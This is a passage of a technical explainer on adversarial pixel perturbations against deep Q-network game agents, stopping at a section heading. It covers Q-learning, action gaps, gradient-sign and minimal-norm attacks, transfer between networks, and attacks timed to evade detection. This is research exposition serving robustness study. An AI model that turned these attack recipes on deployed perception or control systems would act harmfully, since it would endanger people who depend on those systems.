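# Adversarial observation perturbations and non-robust features in deep Q-networks

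## How a deep Q-network turns pixels into an action

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates, from the pixels on a video game's screen, how much reward each available action will bring. The agent playing the game then takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. It outscored earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

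An adversarial observation perturbation changes the pixels a deep Q-network (DQN) receives, but not the game itself. The change is computed so that the network gives its highest value estimate to a different action. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that changes too small for a person to notice could sharply lower a trained DQN's score. One explanation is that such networks rely on non-robust features, patterns in the input that help prediction during training but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Comparing this explanation with others requires knowing how a DQN chooses an action.

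### One decision in Pong

In Pong, two paddles bat a ball across the screen. The agent controls one paddle and receives a reward of 1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses it. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) uses a version with three actions, in effect up, down and stay.

The emulator draws a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels sixty times a second. A preprocessing step turns the image grey and reduces it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame shows where a ball is but not where it is heading, so the network takes the last four frames as input, a total of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The agent typically picks an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes about fifteen decisions a second.

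The stack passes through convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. The 2013 network had two of these layers, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units. The later standard version has three convolutional layers and about 1.5 million adjustable weights. The network has one output per action, so a single pass produces an estimate, called a Q-value, for every action.

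If the network outputs Q-values of 0.71 for up, 0.70 for stay and 0.66 for down, the agent moves up. This is the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value in the current observation. The agent would make the same choice if up led by 1 instead of 0.01. During training the agent also makes some random moves, but outside training its choice is deterministic, so the same 28,224 input numbers always produce the same action.

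The network never receives the ball's coordinates and, as Mnih and colleagues stress, it has no access to the emulator's internal state. Any information about the ball in the Q-values must come from the pixels' grey levels.

### The target, the loss and double Q-learning

The network estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the discounted future reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won fifty decisions from now (a little over three seconds of Pong) counts for about 0.61 of a point.

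Nobody supplies the correct Q-values. Training exploits the fact that they have to be consistent from one moment to the next: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation that follows. The agent plays, mixing random moves with greedy ones, and stores each step in a memory as a situation $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next situation $s'$. The training program then draws stored steps at random and computes for each a target

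$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-),$$

and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right].$$

The weights $\theta^-$ belong to a second copy of the network, the target network. The program updates this copy only at intervals so that the target does not shift with every adjustment to the main network. If the action "stay" brought no reward and the best value in the next situation is 0.72, the target is 0.99 × 0.72 ≈ 0.713. An output of 0.70 for "stay" is slightly too low, so the update raises it slightly.

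The maximum in the target causes trouble. Q-values contain errors, and the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be one whose error happens to be positive. If three actions are really worth the same and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the largest estimate will on average be too high by one half. The inflated number then enters the next target, and the error spreads. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, measured this in trained DQNs and found the estimates well above the rewards that the agents went on to collect, in some games vastly so. Their remedy, Double DQN, splits the maximum into two jobs. The current network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value:

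$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big).$$

An action that one set of weights overrates is less likely to get an inflated value from the other. In the scores Wang and colleagues list for both methods, the average rises from 19.5 to 20.9 in Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, and from about 5,900 to 16,500 in the submarine game Seaquest. Many later experiments on perturbed observations use networks trained this way. The training method doesn't change the network's input, its outputs or the greedy rule.

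Both versions of the loss compare one number with another, averaged over the frames and actions that the agent's own play produces. Neither contains a term for which pixels should carry the information. Imagine one network that computes its values from the ball's position and speed, and another that computes them from some faint pattern of grey that happened to accompany those positions in training. If their outputs agree on every stored frame, their losses are identical. The loss also leaves the values unconstrained on frames that the agent never meets, and a frame with a few pixels altered by hand is one of those. (This does not make the choice of pixels arbitrary. The filters, the starting weights and the training procedure all favour some solutions over others. But low loss alone is no evidence about which solution the training has reached.)

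### The action gap

The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values for an observation. In the Pong example it is 0.71 − 0.70 = 0.01. A perturbation can change the greedy action only if it shifts the difference between two outputs by more than this gap. Raising or lowering all the outputs equally has no effect on the action.

The gap between the two highest action values is often very small compared with the values themselves. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of roughly 0.04 and an average value of about 15 across the situations visited by a Double DQN trained on Seaquest. At these averages, an error of 0.3% of the value is enough to reorder the top two actions.

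Most of this follows from the speed of the game. While the ball is on the far side of the court, a paddle that moves the wrong way for a fifteenth of a second can move back at the next decision and still meet the ball, so the right and wrong actions are worth nearly the same. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, make this point about Atari games generally, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, turn it into a theorem. Let each decision last a time $h$. Holding action $a$ for that long earns a reward of about $r(s,a)\,h$ and moves the game from $s$ to about $s + F(s,a)\,h$, where $F$ describes how the action drives the game. If $V(s)$ is the value of the situation under the agent's way of playing, and if it varies smoothly, then

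$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,h + \gamma^{h}\, V\big(s + F(s,a)\,h\big) = V(s) + O(h).$$

All actions share the large term $V(s)$ and differ only in the remainder, which shrinks in proportion to $h$. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same scaling for the action gap itself. Once the network's errors are larger than the remainder, its ranking of the actions is unreliable. Pong violates the smoothness condition when the ball is about to pass the edge of the paddle, because one step then decides the point and the true gap can be as large as the reward at stake.

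*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that the gap measures the loss from departing from the best action just once and then playing perfectly. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that when the gap is small, confusing two actions is more likely but the loss from doing so is slight. This applies to a single mistake, so a small gap does not guarantee that repeated mistakes are harmless.

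Bellemare and colleagues give a toy example in which the two losses differ. An agent can eat cake, which gives a reward of 1 but a 50% chance of moving permanently to a bad state, or abstain, which gives no reward and leaves it where it is. They set the value of the bad state so that abstaining is worth 0 and eating once, then abstaining forever, is worth −0.01 (any small number would do), which makes the gap 0.01. An agent whose estimates are off by slightly more than that will eat every time and lose 0.01/(1 − γ/2) in total, or nearly 0.02 with γ = 0.99. In general, the loss from a run of bad actions is the discounted sum of the true gaps along the way. In Pong, fifty consecutive choices that each give up 0.01 lose about 0.4 of a point, and the actual loss would usually be larger because the gaps widen as the paddle drifts from the ball's path.

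The gap between the network's outputs for different actions determines how hard the greedy action is to flip. The expected return lost through a flip depends on the gap between the actions' true values, which may differ from the gap between the outputs.

### Changing the pixels and leaving the game alone

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives the standard formal definition of an observation perturbation. An adversary replaces the true state $s$ with an altered version $\nu(s)$, and the agent picks its action from $\nu(s)$, but the game continues from $s$. For example, altering the pixels to show Pong's ball lower than it is does not change the real ball's path. Unlike an opponent's moves in a game, a perturbation cannot change the true state directly, so it can lower the agent's score only by changing the agent's actions.

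The size of a perturbation depends on how one measures it. Write $\eta$ for the list of changes to the 28,224 input numbers, each of which Huang and colleagues scale to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Three measures, or norms, are in common use:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|, \qquad \|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \eta_i^2}, \qquad \|\eta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\eta_i|.$$

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of changes, and the l1 norm is the total amount of change. Shifting every pixel value by 0.001 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.001, an l2 norm of 0.168 and an l1 norm of about 28. Turning 28 black pixels white gives almost the same l1 norm, but the l-infinity norm is 1, a thousand times larger, and the l2 norm is 5.3.

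A limit on one norm permits quite different changes to an image from a limit on another. Huang and colleagues show both kinds on a DQN playing Pong, using the fast gradient sign method, which quickly computes a perturbation from the network's gradients. Under an l-infinity limit, the change was so faint that converting the image to 8-bit grey levels erased it. Under an l1 limit, the best perturbation added a clearly visible fake ball below the real one. The agent missed the ball both times, but the two failures need different explanations, because a second ball might well fool a person too.

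### What causes reward and what accompanies it

The fake ball raises the question of what the network should respond to. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the agent and its game as a causal chain in which the game's internal state determines the pixels, the pixels determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the action. An experimenter can intervene at different points in the chain. Adversarial noise changes the pixels but not the game state, while moving the ball inside the emulator changes the state, from which the game then draws new pixels.

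A causal variable is a quantity in the game that changes future reward when it is changed. We can test for one by altering the quantity inside the game, pressing the same buttons as before, and comparing the rewards that follow. If we move Pong's ball towards the edge of the court, the paddle that would have met it misses, so the ball's position is a causal variable. The background colour is not, because the same buttons still win the same points after we change it. We have to keep the buttons the same because a new background may change which ones a DQN presses, and therefore its score, without changing how the game responds to them. The grey pixels that depict the ball are not a causal variable either, since painting over them in the network's input doesn't move anything in the emulator.

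The network never has to make this distinction during training, because every frame in the agent's memory comes from the game's own drawing routine. The pixels and the state behind them always change together, so a cue that accompanies a causal variable could predict reward just as well as the variable itself. Wang and colleagues offer a suggestive example from the driving game Enduro. They trained a variant of the DQN that estimates the value of the situation separately from the relative merits of the actions, then calculated which pixels each estimate was most sensitive to. The estimate of the situation's value depended on the horizon, where new cars appear, but also on the displayed score, even though changing those digits in the image would not affect the cars.

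Sensitivity maps of this kind are weak evidence on their own. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on such maps, and only three had more direct experimental support. Even a real dependence on the score display need not affect play, because the greedy action depends on the differences between Q-values, and a cue that raises every Q-value equally does not change them. It therefore matters whether those differences respond to the things in the game that cause reward or to patterns of grey that merely accompanied them in the training frames.

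## Small pixel changes that flip the greedy action

To close the action gap, an adversary needs to know which pixels affect it and in which direction. The network's gradients contain this information. Backpropagation, which computes how the training loss changes with each weight, can just as easily compute how an output changes with each pixel.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used such gradients to fool image classifiers with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and little compute. Huang and colleagues applied it to game-playing networks in 2017, and new attacks on DQNs still use it as a baseline.

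### A gradient for a greedy choice

Let $x$ be the 28,224 input numbers and let $J(x)$ be a loss that the adversary wants to raise. For a small perturbation $\eta$,

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i \eta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x).$$

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, and the term is largest when the pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient entry, lighter if $g_i$ is positive and darker if it is negative. The best perturbation under this approximation is therefore

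$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big).$$

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of each entry, so a pixel that hardly matters changes as much as one that matters a lot.

For an image classifier, $J$ is the training loss measured against the correct label. A game frame has no label, so Huang and colleagues assume that the trained network plays well and use its greedy action $a^*$ as the label. This gives $J(x) = -\log \pi(a^*|x)$, where $\pi(a^*|x)$ is the probability that the agent picks $a^*$.

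This method works directly for a network that outputs probabilities, but a DQN always takes its greedy action. In the Pong example, with Q-values of 0.71 for up, 0.70 for stay and 0.66 for down, the probability of up is 1. Lightening one pixel very slightly may lower the Q-value of up to 0.7099, but the probability of up is still 1. The probability changes only where the top two actions tie. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every input, so it doesn't show the method how to change the pixels.

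Huang and colleagues get round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that vary smoothly:

$$\pi(a|x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}.$$

They use it only to compute the perturbation. The agent goes on playing greedily. Differentiating $J$ with this definition gives

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{b \neq a^*} \pi(b|x)\,\big[\nabla_x Q(x,b) - \nabla_x Q(x,a^*)\big].$$

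Each bracket is the direction in pixel space that most quickly closes the gap between the greedy action and one rival, and the softmax sets the weight on each rival. For the Pong values, the probabilities are 0.340, 0.337 and 0.323, so stay and down get almost equal weight even though stay is 0.01 behind the greedy action and down is 0.05 behind. The method lowers the greedy action's value relative to its rivals in general, without specifying which rival will overtake it. With only two actions, there is one bracket, and its positive weight has no effect because the sign function removes it.

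### How tiny changes add up

Take an imaginary network with two actions whose action gap is a linear function of the pixels. Each of the 28,224 inputs has a weight in the gap, positive or negative, with an average size of 0.01. If the adversary moves every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that shrinks the gap, every contribution has the same sign and the total is

$$28{,}224 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.28.$$

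Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down. The contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero and, if the weights are all about the same size, the typical total is

$$\sqrt{28{,}224} \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.002.$$

Both perturbations have the same l-infinity norm and would look equally faint. The aligned one is 28 times larger than it needs to be to close the gap of 0.01 in the Pong example. The random one would close it only if its effect on the gap were about six times the typical size, which happens roughly once in a billion tries.

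Goodfellow and colleagues use this arithmetic to show that a perturbation can have a larger effect as the number of inputs grows, even when the largest change to any pixel stays the same. They compare this to "accidental steganography," in which the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even though other signals in the image are much stronger.

The advantage of an aligned perturbation over random noise depends on how widely the weights are spread across the inputs. It is largest when the weights are equal, at a factor of 168, the square root of the number of inputs. If the gap depended on only 100 pixels, the advantage would be at most a factor of ten.

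A DQN is nonlinear, but each of its units is linear over a range of inputs, so the linear approximation holds until enough units change slope. Huang and colleagues remark that the linear pieces in trained networks are often surprisingly large. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested something close to this on image classifiers. They moved in a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one and recorded the output for the wrong class. Across 1,000 test images from each of two standard datasets, that output rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

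### Searching for the smallest change

The fast gradient sign method takes one step of a size fixed in advance. If the step fails, a better one may still exist, and if it succeeds it may be far larger than necessary. A common refinement takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each and keeps the total within the same limit. Carlini and Wagner go further and search for the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose a particular target $t$. Written for a DQN, with Q-values in place of a classifier's raw outputs, the search minimises

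$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{a\neq t} Q(x',a) - Q(x',t),\ 0\Big),$$

while keeping every pixel between black and white. The function $f$ measures how far the target falls short of the best action. If the target is down, $f$ starts at 0.71 − 0.66 = 0.05 and reaches zero when down draws level with the leader.

The constant $c$ controls the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making it succeed. If $c$ is too low, the search stays at the original image, because any change increases the size penalty more than it reduces the attack loss. If it is too high, the search ends with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner try twenty values by binary search, run up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each, and keep the smallest $c$ that works. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they write it as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and search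 over $w$ instead.

They also compared seven versions of $f$, which produced perturbations that differed in size by up to a factor of three. The usual cross-entropy loss did poorly. A confident classifier's probabilities barely change near the original image and then change very sharply further out, so no single value of $c$ works for the whole search. This is probably less of a problem for a DQN with action gaps of a few hundredths, because its softmax probabilities are already nearly equal.

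In the linear example, the smallest perturbation that closes a gap of 0.01 has an l2 norm of about 0.006, or 0.000035 per pixel. For a real network, the search gives only an upper limit on the smallest norm, since gradient descent may miss a smaller perturbation. A better search can still make a large difference. One defence for image classifiers had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

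Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied this search to DQNs. They measured the perturbation's size by the largest change to any pixel and stopped once this was below 0.007, just under two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. They chose the action with the lowest Q-value as the target.

### Aiming at the worst action

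For a classifier, one wrong label is usually as good as another. A game is different, because moving Pong's paddle the wrong way may cost a point while standing still for a moment costs almost nothing. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore define a successful attack as one that makes the agent more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value, $a_w$. Their loss is

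$$J_w(x) = -\log \pi(a_w|x),$$

which the adversary tries to lower. They point out that making the best action less likely, as Huang and colleagues do, need not make the worst one more likely. In the Pong example the probability could all go to stay, at a cost of 0.01 by the network's own estimates, when down would have cost 0.05.

Their attack on a Double DQN also compares candidate perturbations before choosing one. It computes the gradient of $J_w$ at the true observation, scales it to a fixed length, and tries several random distances along that line. For each candidate, it finds the action the agent would take given the altered observation, then looks up that action's value in the true state. It keeps the candidate that leads to the least valuable action. This check matters because a perturbation aimed at the worst action may make the agent choose a different one.

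Pattanaik and colleagues compared the attacks on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Their own attack did the most damage. Random sampling, in which the adversary tries several noisy observations and keeps the most harmful, came second, ahead of the fast gradient sign method. This ranking is not good evidence about Atari games, because the pole problem has only four input numbers and the car problem two. With so few inputs, the small changes in an aligned perturbation add up to little, and a handful of random tries covers most of the possible directions. The experiment does show that a Double DQN can be vulnerable even without thousands of input pixels. An older kind of Q-learner, built from smooth bell-shaped functions, held up better on the same problems.

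The worst-action attack depends on the network ranking the actions correctly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* raises this objection for agents with continuous actions, where a separate network estimates the values. If those estimates are poor, following them gives the adversary no useful direction. In a DQN, the adversary chooses its target using the same estimates the agent uses to choose its actions. If the agent has rarely tried the lowest-ranked action, the network's estimate of how bad it is may be wrong.

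### Four games, three training methods

Huang and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some agents with DQN and others with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) or trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which both train a network to output action probabilities directly. All the agents had the architecture of the 2013 DQN, so differences between them must come from training.

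For each game and method, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, though in a few cases only one met this threshold. They then perturbed every observation during play and averaged the score over ten games.

In many cases an l-infinity perturbation of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring 8-bit grey levels, so an adversary could not carry out this attack by altering an 8-bit image, and would need to change the pixel values after the game's preprocessing has converted them to fractions. The l-infinity result is therefore better evidence about the function the network has learned than about what someone could do to a screen or a camera. Carlini and Wagner round their images to whole grey levels, and on one large image classifier they still changed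 the answer by altering only the last bit of each pixel.

DQN agents were more susceptible than A3C and TRPO agents, especially to l-infinity perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Small action gaps may be one reason. A3C and TRPO adjust action probabilities directly, while a DQN's loss penalizes inaccurate action values but not small gaps between them. Lin and colleagues, who perturbed a varying share of the frames, also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, but not in Pong.

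Huang and colleagues gave the three norms comparable budgets. For a given $\epsilon$, the l2 and l1 perturbations may be as large, in their own norms, as one that changes every pixel by $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ the l1 budget is about 28. The adversary uses it on the pixels with the largest gradient entries, changing each as much as possible before moving to the next. At equal $\epsilon$, the l1 perturbations lowered scores the most, as the linear approximation predicts. Except where pixels are already too light or too dark to change, concentrating a fixed total change on the most influential pixels is never worse than spreading it evenly, and it is much better if a few pixels have far larger weights than the rest.

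### The invisible change and the fake ball

Huang and colleagues' two Pong examples, the invisible l-infinity change and the fake ball under the l1 limit, illustrate this difference. The program selected the pixels where a given amount of grey would most undermine the greedy action, and those pixels formed a ball, although it had not been programmed to draw one. If the DQN ignored the ball and relied on some accidental background texture, there would be no reason for the most effective pixels to form a ball. The example is good evidence that the network's action values respond to something in the image that looks like a ball, and do so roughly as a player would want, since the ball's position is a causal variable in Pong.

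The invisible perturbation and the change to a few pixels both come from the same kind of gradient, but the first uses only the signs of its entries and the second uses only the largest entries. Suppose that 28 pixels around a possible ball position each have a weight of 0.5 in the action gap, and the remaining 28,196 each have a weight of 0.01. Changing the 28 pixels from black to white moves the gap by 14. Changing every pixel by 0.001 moves it by about 0.3, and less than 5% of that comes from the ball pixels. A network can therefore respond fifty times more strongly to each ball pixel than to any other pixel and still be vulnerable to an invisible attack that hardly uses the ball pixels.

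A DQN can track the ball and still have thousands of weak sensitivities elsewhere that an adversary can trigger together, though no natural frame does. The fake ball is limited evidence, because it is a single illustration from one game and a gradient describes the network's response only close to one frame. It also doesn't show whether the weak sensitivities are useful in ordinary play. They might respond to faint patterns that helped the network predict reward, or they might be leftovers from training that do no harm because natural frames never trigger them together.

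### Perturbations made for another network

Huang and colleagues tested whether the weak sensitivities were accidents of one network's starting weights by computing perturbations on one trained agent and applying them to another's inputs. If the sensitivities were accidents, the perturbations would act like random noise on any other network. The two agents had different starting weights but the same training method in one version of the test, and different training methods as well in the other.

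The perturbations lost some of their effect in the first case and more in the second, but even across training methods they still lowered scores significantly for most games, particularly at larger $\epsilon$. The l1 perturbations transferred best. For most combinations of game and method, those made for an agent trained in a different way did nearly as much damage as those made for the target itself. This would make sense if l1 perturbations often resemble the fake ball. Any agent that plays Pong well has to respond to the ball, however it was trained, whereas sensitivities to fainter changes could differ more between networks. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the l1 perturbations looked like objects, so this explanation is a guess.

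Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had found transfer between DQNs slightly earlier, using their own version of Pong. They took 100 random observations from the agent's memory and tried to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. One method was the fast gradient sign method. The other, which changes the most influential pixels one after another until the network's choice switches, succeeded every time. They then trained a second DQN with a similar architecture and different starting weights on the same stored experience, and more than 70% of the perturbations also affected it.

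The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in strategy games where attacks designed for a DQN also worked against other DQNs and against agents trained by two policy-based methods. Attacks designed for one of the policy-based methods transferred too, but the adversary had to perturb the agent more often.

Transfer rules out the idea that the sensitivities belong entirely to one set of weights. It doesn't say where they come from. Separately trained networks for the same game see much the same images, and in these early experiments they also had the same kind of convolutional layers. Two networks could share a sensitivity because the pattern really does help predict reward, or because similar filters trained on similar frames tend to develop the same quirks. (Transfer between different games would remove one of these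 shared factors.)

### Is random noise enough?

A fragile agent might fail under any disturbance, in which case the direction of an adversarial perturbation would not be special. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared adversarial perturbations with non-adversarial ones in Pong. They used an A3C agent rather than a DQN, and it received a smaller image of 42 by 42 pixels.

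The agent played about as well as before when random noise between 0 and 0.02 was added to each pixel, but its play collapsed when the maximum was raised to 0.05. The fast gradient sign method, tested at 0.001 and 0.005 per pixel, defeated the agent at levels lower than random noise required by an order of magnitude or more. The linear picture gives a similar figure: for an image of 42 × 42 = 1,764 pixels, an aligned perturbation has an advantage over noise of at most √1,764 = 42.

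The noise in this comparison could only lighten pixels, so it brightened the image, by 0.025 on average at the higher setting. Some of the collapse may be due to this brightening, and noise that left the average brightness unchanged might have needed to be even stronger to have the same effect. That would increase the adversarial perturbation's advantage over noise.

Kos and Song also mapped which action the network chose as they perturbed a single frame, with the adversarial direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. If the network behaved like the linear example, a single straight line would separate two actions and the random direction would hardly matter. Their map was instead a patchwork, even after they merged buttons that have the same effect in Pong. Part of this may come from random sampling, which a DQN's greedy action doesn't involve. An A3C agent draws its action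 at random from its probabilities, and they plotted the most common of only seven draws at each point, so any region where two actions are almost equally likely would look speckled.

For DQNs, the evidence so far that a perturbation's direction matters is the arithmetic and the tiny size of the perturbations that worked for Huang and colleagues. The noise comparison supports this indirectly, since it comes from a related kind of agent.

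### What newer attacks have added

These founding results come from networks that were small even by 2017 standards. Later attacks differ mainly in how they produce the perturbation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a progression from single-step gradient attacks to adversaries trained by reinforcement learning, and then to attacks that coordinate their perturbations across time steps.

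In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on recorded sequences of observations, perturbations and actions. It learns to produce each perturbation based on the earlier ones, favouring those that most reduce the agent's long-term reward. They also reran the fast gradient sign method in Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in the table is a successor to TRPO.

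| Average score in Breakout (He and colleagues) | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 356 | 385 | 416 | 427 |
| Fast gradient sign, using the agent's own gradients | 34 | 35 | 35 | 41 |
| Fast gradient sign, using a substitute agent | 118 | 120 | 128 | 130 |
| Transformer attack, with access to the agent | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Transformer attack, using a substitute agent | 28 | 20 | 22 | 20 |

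The older attack still removes about 90% of the score from all four agents, and DQN is not clearly the weakest. Perturbations computed on a substitute model remove about two thirds of the score, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on transfer. The newer attack improves most on the older one when the adversary has no access to the agent.

*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) proposes an attack in which the adversary draws one perturbation at random from a specially designed distribution and adds it to every observation until the episode ends, without aligning it to the current frame.

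Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, question whether attacks should be limited by a small norm. They argue that attacks within such limits rarely change what an image shows. In a driving simulator, a perturbation of up to 15 grey levels per pixel adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians in place. Their attack uses an image generator trained on ordinary play to produce a plausible next frame from recent ones. The DQN's values steer the generator towards a frame that will make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true situation. The resulting frame can show a crossing with no visible noise and the pedestrians removed.

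Applying this attack to every frame lowered an undefended DQN's score in Pong from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. In Freeway, one version reduced the score from 34.1 to 1.2. When the DQN had a defence that cleans up its observations, the older norm-limited attacks left its Freeway score between 28.5 and 30.8, while the two versions of the new attack reduced it to 21.8 and 10.6.

This attack is similar to the fake ball but on a larger scale, and its results should be interpreted with the same caution. An agent that chose its actions only from the positions of the cars would also walk into traffic if the picture showed an empty road, so a low score under such an attack isn't evidence that the network relies on the wrong features. The invisible perturbations are harder to explain because they change the action even though the ball, the paddles and the cars all look the same as before.

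## Attacks timed by the network's own action values

Huang and colleagues perturbed every observation the agent received. In Pong, many of these perturbations achieve nothing, because the agent has time to correct a wrong move while the ball is far away. An adversary who wants to avoid detection would do better to perturb only the frames where a wrong move loses the point. Lin and colleagues found a way to pick these frames that takes little computation, using the action values of the network under attack. The method can only work if those values contain information about which moments matter, even though a faint perturbation is enough to reorder them.

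### Choosing when to perturb

Lin and colleagues first write down the ideal attack. An episode has $L$ steps with observations $s_1, \dots, s_L$. At each step the adversary sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 (perturb) or 0 (leave alone) and picks a perturbation $\delta_t$. If the adversary may perturb at most $\Gamma$ steps, the problem is

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_L), \qquad \bar s_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma,$$

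where $R_1$ is the reward the agent can expect from the first step onwards.

This is a mixed-integer problem, which is hard to solve because it combines a yes-or-no choice about attacking at each step with continuous pixel changes. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 steps out of 100, and Atari episodes are usually longer than 100 steps. The adversary also can't decide each step separately, because a perturbation at step 10 that makes the agent move the paddle changes every later observation, and so changes what a perturbation at step 11 could achieve.

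They therefore replace the problem with a rule that looks only at the current frame. For a DQN, the rule takes the softmax probabilities $\pi(a|s_t)$ that Huang and colleagues also used and subtracts the lowest from the highest:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a|s_t) - \min_a \pi(a|s_t).$$

For an A3C agent, the preference score comes from the network's output probabilities. The adversary perturbs the frame whenever this score reaches a threshold $\beta$. A higher threshold means fewer perturbed frames, so $\beta$ replaces $\Gamma$ in controlling how many frames are perturbed, although the adversary can't use it to fix that number in advance.

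Once a frame passes the threshold, the adversary runs the Carlini–Wagner search for a small perturbation that makes the lowest-valued action the greedy one.

### Two frames from Pong

Suppose the ball is close to the paddle and the network outputs 1.20 for up, 1.10 for stay and 0.60 for down. The softmax probabilities are 0.408, 0.369 and 0.224, and the score is about 0.18. In another frame, the ball is on the far side of the court and the outputs are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. The probabilities are 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, and the score is about 0.007. With a threshold of 0.1, the adversary perturbs only the near frame, to make the agent go down instead of up. This switch lowers the estimated action value by 0.60, compared with 0.02 for the same switch in the far frame.

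Adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change the score, so a situation that is promising whatever the agent does won't trigger an attack. But the score does depend on the scale of the Q-values. If each point were worth ten times as much and the Q-values grew to match, the scores would be about 0.73 and 0.07. A threshold that suits one game may be useless in another, so the adversary has to set it for each agent.

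The score also does not account for actions between the best and the worst. *Know your Trajectory* (2025), which uses the difference between the best and worst Q-values to find the important moments in an agent's behaviour, warns that a state is less critical than this difference suggests if several actions are good. If staying had a Q-value of 1.19 in the near frame, the score would still be about 0.18, but an attack that only made the agent choose something other than the greedy action might lower the value of its choice by just 0.01. Targeting the lowest-valued action avoids this problem.

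The near frame is harder to attack than the far one. To make "down" the greedy action, the perturbation has to overturn a difference of 0.60, thirty times the difference in the far frame. In the previous section's imaginary linear network, changing every pixel by 0.001 shifted the gap by 0.28, so overturning this difference would take just over 0.002 per pixel. Lin and colleagues allowed up to 0.007. Small action gaps help to explain why greedy actions flip so easily, but a timed attack targets the frames where the values are furthest apart, so if it works there, small gaps can't be the whole explanation.

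### A quarter of the steps

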